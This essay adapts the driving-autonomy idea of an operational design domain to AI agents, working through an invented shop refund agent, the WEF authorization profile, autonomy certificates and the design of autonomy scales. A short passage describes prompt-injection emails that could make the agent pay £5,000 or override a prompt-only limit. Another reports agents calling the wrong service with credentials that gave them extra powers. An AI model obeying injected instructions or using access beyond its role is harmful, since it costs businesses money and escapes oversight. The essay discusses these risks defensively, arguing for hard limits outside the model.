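Several proposals extend the operational design domain from cars to other software. Eliot suggested it for legal reasoning in 2020, so that developers could divide the law into portions and automate the more suitable ones first. *Elements Of Legislation For Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) applies the idea to systems that help run companies, and points out that much of such a system's operating environment consists of laws and how people and other AI systems interpret them. A parliament could therefore move an agent outside its domain by changing the law, even if the software stayed the same. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), which draws on British law for automated vehicles, assigns levels by considering who is in control, the agent's range of functions and its access to outside tools.

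The World Economic Forum's guide contains the most detailed version, called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. It is a document that authorises one agent to do one job in one setting, so a company that uses the same agent for refunds and for recruitment needs two. It has seven sections:

- A: what the agent is for, and what is out of bounds.
- B: where it works, including the users, computer systems, types of data, languages and legal jurisdictions.
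- C: which actions it may take, which it may take only on certain conditions, and which it may never take. This section also lists "consequential events", such as those with legal or financial effects, and the human checks each one needs.
- D: how software enforces those limits.
- E: what evidence the agent needs before release, and before anyone gives it more authority.
- F: a record of monitoring, incidents and changes.
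- G: who approved the agent, when they must review it, and what would require a new approval.

The agent's builders describe its abilities and known weaknesses. Its users define its role and limits, and the company's risk and legal staff must approve the result before the agent is deployed.

Sections A and B roughly correspond to an operational design domain. Section C has no real counterpart in J3016, because a car can do only a few things, such as steer, brake and signal. An agent with an email account and a company card can do thousands of things under the same conditions, so bounding it requires a list of actions as well as a list of conditions.

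### A refund agent

Here is an invented example. An online shop has an agent that deals with refund requests, within five limits:

| Limit | Setting | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to £100 | The payment software rejects anything larger |
| Age of order | Up to 60 days | The payment software compares the dates |
| Language | English | A language detector, which is sometimes wrong |
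| Subject | Late, missing or damaged goods | The AI model's own judgement |
| Tools | Look up the customer's order, refund the original card, reply to the customer | The agent has no access to anything else |

Before every payment or reply, the system checks whether the ticket is still within all five limits. If it isn't, or if the system can't determine this, the agent has left its domain and must hand the ticket to a person. It makes no payment, tells the customer that a person will reply, and queues the ticket with a note of everything it has done.

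The ticket can wait safely in the queue until morning, so nobody has to stand by. In the same way, a Level 4 car can stop on the hard shoulder without a driver ready to take over. If the same agent answered the telephone, somebody would have to be ready to take the call, as a driver must be at Level 3.

The shop receives 10,000 tickets a month, of which 8,200 fall inside the domain when they arrive. Of those, 3 percent, or 246, leave it midway. For example, a customer who complained about a late parcel might mention in her second message that the charger in it caught fire. People handle these tickets and the 1,800 that were outside from the start:

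1,800 + 246 = 2,046

The agent finishes the other 7,954. The shop could truthfully advertise that its agent completes 97 percent of the tickets it accepts, or about 80 percent of all tickets.

The figure of 246 counts only the departures that the system noticed. If its test misses one in ten, there were about 273, and the agent settled 27 tickets that it should have handed over. A test that missed more would send fewer tickets to people and make the agent look more independent. To measure how many the test misses, somebody has to reread a sample of the tickets the agent finished.

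### What a wider domain gains and costs

Suppose the shop raises the limit from £100 to £250, which brings another 900 tickets into the domain. These are more complicated, so 8 percent of them (72) leave it midway and the agent finishes 828. People now handle 1,218 tickets a month instead of 2,046. If each ticket takes a person six minutes and staff cost £20 an hour, the shop saves £2 a ticket, or £1,656 a month.

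It also pays for more mistakes. Say these refunds average £170, and that staff wrongly pay 0.5 percent of them while the agent wrongly pays 2 percent. The extra loss is:

828 × (0.02 − 0.005) × £170 ≈ £2,111

The shop would be about £455 a month worse off. It would break even if the agent's error rate were about 1.7 percent, and would gain about £950 a month if the rate were 1 percent. The sensible limit therefore depends on how well the agent handles the new tickets, which its record on the old ones may not show.

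Adding a language may require more test tickets than the shop can collect quickly. Suppose 40 tickets a month are in Welsh, and the shop wants to be 95 percent confident that the agent wrongly pays fewer than 1 percent of them. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used for miles driven without a death, the shop would have to check about 300 tickets even if it found no errors. Collecting that many would take seven and a half months, and the agent would then save at most £80 a month, so the shop may do better to leave Welsh outside the agent's bounds, as a driving system might exclude mountain roads.

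### Who checks, and for how long?

In driving, the manufacturer decides which level its own system has. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body make that decision for agents by issuing "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and surroundings. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company.

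To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The issuer would run its own private tests. If the agent passed, the certificate would go into its metadata, where other developers and agents could read it. Feng and colleagues think this would also help people combine agents sensibly. A team of only Level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of Level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer it.

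The certificate would cover only the version the issuer tested. If the shop also let its refund agent change delivery addresses, or moved it from email to live chat, the certificate would no longer be valid and the developer would have to reapply. Liu and colleagues likewise tell users to reassess an agent whenever its abilities, tools or setting change.

This principle is sound, since a new tool may change an agent considerably. But it could take a lot of work. If a supplier updates the underlying model every month, the shop needs 12 renewals a year. Feng and colleagues propose a faster procedure for minor updates, but someone would have to decide which updates are minor before tests have shown what they changed.

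A certificate would also leave out most of what the shop needs to know. It would limit how independently the agent works but wouldn't guarantee that its refunds are correct. A lower autonomy level doesn't always mean less risk, either. Feng and colleagues consider the risks similar for a Level 5 agent that can earn money by itself and a Level 4 agent that can do so once a user clicks "approve".

### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

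A taxi company can draw its service area on a map, and the car can check its position against the map many times a second, but most of an agent's domain is defined only in words. The refund agent may be allowed to deal with "damaged goods", yet it may be unclear whether that includes a jumper that shrank in the wash. A single message can also be partly inside the domain and partly outside it, such as when a customer asks for £30 back for a broken lamp and adds that she is suing over the burn on her hand.

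Software can check some limits on a car or an agent exactly, such as a street or a sum of money, but the system has to recognise others for itself. For example, a map doesn't show where the next flood will be, and Waymos in Atlanta drove into one inside their service area. An agent usually has many more limits of this second kind than a car does.

People also have more reason to attack an agent's limits than a robotaxi's. Hardly anyone would gain by luring a robotaxi across a boundary, but a fraudster would gain a lot from an email that persuaded the refund agent to pay £5,000. Liu and colleagues describe attacks in which somebody hides instructions in a document or web page and an AI system carries them out. If the £100 limit is just a sentence in the agent's instructions, a cleverly worded email might override it, but the email can't change a limit set in the payment software.

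The other difference is how much an agent can reach. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "action space" to mean everything an agent can get at through its tools, permissions and connected systems. This space is often much larger than the job requires. If the shop had given the refund agent an ordinary staff login, the agent could have refunded any order for any amount. A car has to drive to the edge of its area before it can leave, but an agent can leave in one step by using a tool for something it wasn't meant to do. According to INFORMS, companies have already reported agents calling the wrong software service with credentials that gave them extra powers.

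The best remedy is to limit the agent's tools to what the job requires. The refund agent's payment tool accepts an order number and an amount, sends money only to the card that paid for the order, and refuses anything over £100. The World Economic Forum recommends fixed controls like these, outside the model, with stricter limits on irreversible actions. It also has a rule that when one agent calls another, the second may do only what both have permission to do. If the refund agent calls a payments agent that can send £5,000, the limit is still £100.

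Restricting an agent to a few tools works for refunds because the job needs only three. A coding agent needs to run programs that nobody has written yet, and a research agent needs the open web. Limiting either to a few safe functions would make it useless, so the closest alternative is a sealed environment where mistakes can't affect anything that matters. If an agent needs both powerful tools and access to the outside world, nobody can set a boundary for it as firm as a robotaxi's, and its domain depends largely on its own judgement.

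### What should go at the top of the scale?

Even if most useful agents will have boundaries, a scale of autonomy still needs a top level. That level could be full autonomy, kept as a limit that nobody claims to have reached. Lassiter and Bent observe that classifications of agents already include fully autonomous ones, although they think none is in operation. The best argument for keeping an empty top level is that it shows what the levels below it leave out. Without Level 5, a Level 4 taxi might sound complete, even though it can't take a passenger to a workplace outside its service area.

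But people tend to treat the top of a scale as the goal, and companies like to claim they have reached it. The limit would also need a much stricter definition than most scales have, since Feng and colleagues placed two systems at their Level 5 in 2025. And a level that no system can reach doesn't help anyone classify systems.

Tying the top level to a human standard, such as the performance of an ordinary professional in each of a list of occupations, would at least make that level reachable and testable. But an agent could match an ordinary accountant's average performance and still fail in ways that no group of accountants would. The World Economic Forum points out that many of a company's agents may run on the same model, so they can share a weakness, as a fleet of cars does. Competence also doesn't settle what an agent should be allowed to do. A newly hired accountant may be excellent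 and still need a signature for large payments.

A more drastic answer is to drop levels altogether. The US Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the Department of Defense "abandon the use of 'levels of autonomy'". The board had reviewed many studies of such levels and found them unhelpful to people designing unmanned vehicles. It objected that levels direct attention to the computer rather than to how the computer and its operators work together. It also objected that levels suggest a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission, when it may be flying itself while waiting for a person to choose a target and sharing the route planning. The armed services had also been using the levels as a roadmap, which the board blamed for brittle designs that needed extra staff.

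In place of levels, the board proposed looking at each design in three ways:

- Who uses each automated function, from the operator of one vehicle up to the mission commander.
- How the division of work between people and computers changes between take-off, the main part of the mission and landing.
- What the added autonomy costs elsewhere. The board's example was drone patrols that often took 170 people to support, after demand had outgrown what the system was designed for.

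The refund agent supports the board's point. It looks up orders without asking anyone, pays refunds of up to £100 within fixed rules, and may not pay more. If it also drafted larger refunds for a person to approve, no single number would describe its autonomy. The board also wrote that there are no fully autonomous systems, "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers".

The advice had some effect inside the department. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) still presented the three-part framework to industry three years later. Elsewhere levels spread because people other than designers need a short answer, and SAE published J3016 just 18 months after the board's report. Under British law, as Interface describes it, responsibility moves from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer while the car is driving itself. To apply such a rule, a court needs a line between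 cars that drive themselves and cars that don't, which the framework's three views of a design don't provide. A milder reform would remove only the top level, since the German scale without one classified the cars of its day well enough.

The remaining possibility is to always state a level together with a domain. The shop's agent would be "Level 4 for refunds in English, up to £100, on orders less than 60 days old". A customer or an insurer could understand the claim, and a tester could check it. If the shop raised the limit to £250, the claim would change, whereas on a scale of levels alone the agent would stay at Level 4. An agent with different powers over different actions could have a short list of such statements, which answers the board's objection about single levels.

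Agents described in this way are harder to compare. There is no obvious way to rank a Level 4 refund agent against a Level 3 legal assistant, and a developer could claim a high level by choosing a very easy domain. The description of the domain can also be vague, as the example of the shrunken jumper shows. A single number has the same problems but makes them harder to see. For anyone deciding whether to hand over a particular job, the paired statement seems the most useful of the four designs.

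The biggest weakness of describing an agent by both a level and a domain is that people will quote the level and leave out the domain. SAE pairs Level 4 with an operational design domain, yet headlines and advertisements rarely mention it. A developer could make this omission less likely by putting the domain first and naming the agent after it. "Refunds up to £100" is a duller name than "Level 4 autonomous agent", but a customer who wants £180 back would know to ask for a person.
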